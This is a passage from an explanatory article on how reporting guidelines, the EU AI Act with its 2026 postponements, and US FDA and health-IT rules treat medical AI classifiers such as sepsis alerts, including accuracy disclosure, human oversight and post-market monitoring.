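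- state whether they rebalanced the classes and, if so, how they recalibrated the scores afterwards.

Separate guidelines cover early use on real patients (DECIDE-AI) and randomised trials (CONSORT-AI). None of these guidelines, including TRIPOD+AI, sets a minimum level of performance. A study can follow TRIPOD+AI fully and still describe a classifier that is unfit for use, but readers will be able to tell from the report.

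### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes duties mainly on systems that it classes as high-risk. These are systems for uses listed in an annex, such as the triage of emergency patients, and AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, citing delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

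| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The later date applies to AI covered by the EU's medical device rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK medical devices developments* (2026). A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A sepsis alert that a private hospital buys in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Cars come under separate vehicle laws, which are due to adopt matching requirements later. A mushroom app is probably covered by neither the medical device rules nor the vehicle laws.

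*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires developers to test a system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand and that suit its purpose. They must also judge the remaining risk acceptable. *Article 15* requires them to state the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Under *Article 13*, the instructions must also describe circumstances that could reduce accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups and how to interpret its output.

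These articles don't mention calibration or set a maximum miss rate. A developer could arguably declare only an AUC and an overall accuracy, and a hospital couldn't tell from those how many dangerous cases the system misses at its threshold. Much depends on a technical standard for accuracy and robustness, which was still in development when Spain's AI agency, AESIA, wrote its *Robustness guideline*.

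*Article 14* requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but not the opposite error of ignoring alarms because most are false, which is at least as great a risk with sepsis alerts. *Article 26* requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

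*Article 72* requires developers to keep collecting performance data throughout a system's life. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for their monitoring plans. The guidance could usefully cover warnings that change outcomes. Article 15 addresses feedback loops only in systems that continue to learn after release, but a hospital creates the same problem when it recalibrates a fixed model on data from treated patients.

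The rules for medical AI may change again. A European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the medical device rules the main framework, as Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026). The European Parliament plans to vote on the device reform in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

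### American rules for medical software

In the United States, the main question is whether a program counts as a medical device. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that supports a health professional's decisions if it meets four conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. A program that analyses medical images fails another condition, so it is not exempt.

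Urgent alarms fit the exemption badly because staff have little time to review them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said in 2022 guidance that software is a device if it raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis. In 2024 it authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, the first AI sepsis test to pass its review. The agency relaxed its approach in January 2026 for some programs that offer a single recommendation, provided that clinicians can check the reasoning.

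Developers of AI devices can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance. The plan states what they may change, how they will test each change and what results the changed device must achieve. Recalibration on local patients suits such a plan well because a hospital may need it every year, and a full review each time would discourage it.

A separate rule covers software for patient records. Since January 2025, certified products that include predictive tools have had to come with information about how developers built and tested those tools, including tests on outside data and checks for fairness. The government proposed removing this requirement in December 2025. If it is removed, a hospital that wants a vendor's miss rate, calibration curve and number of dangerous test cases would have to make them a condition of the purchase.
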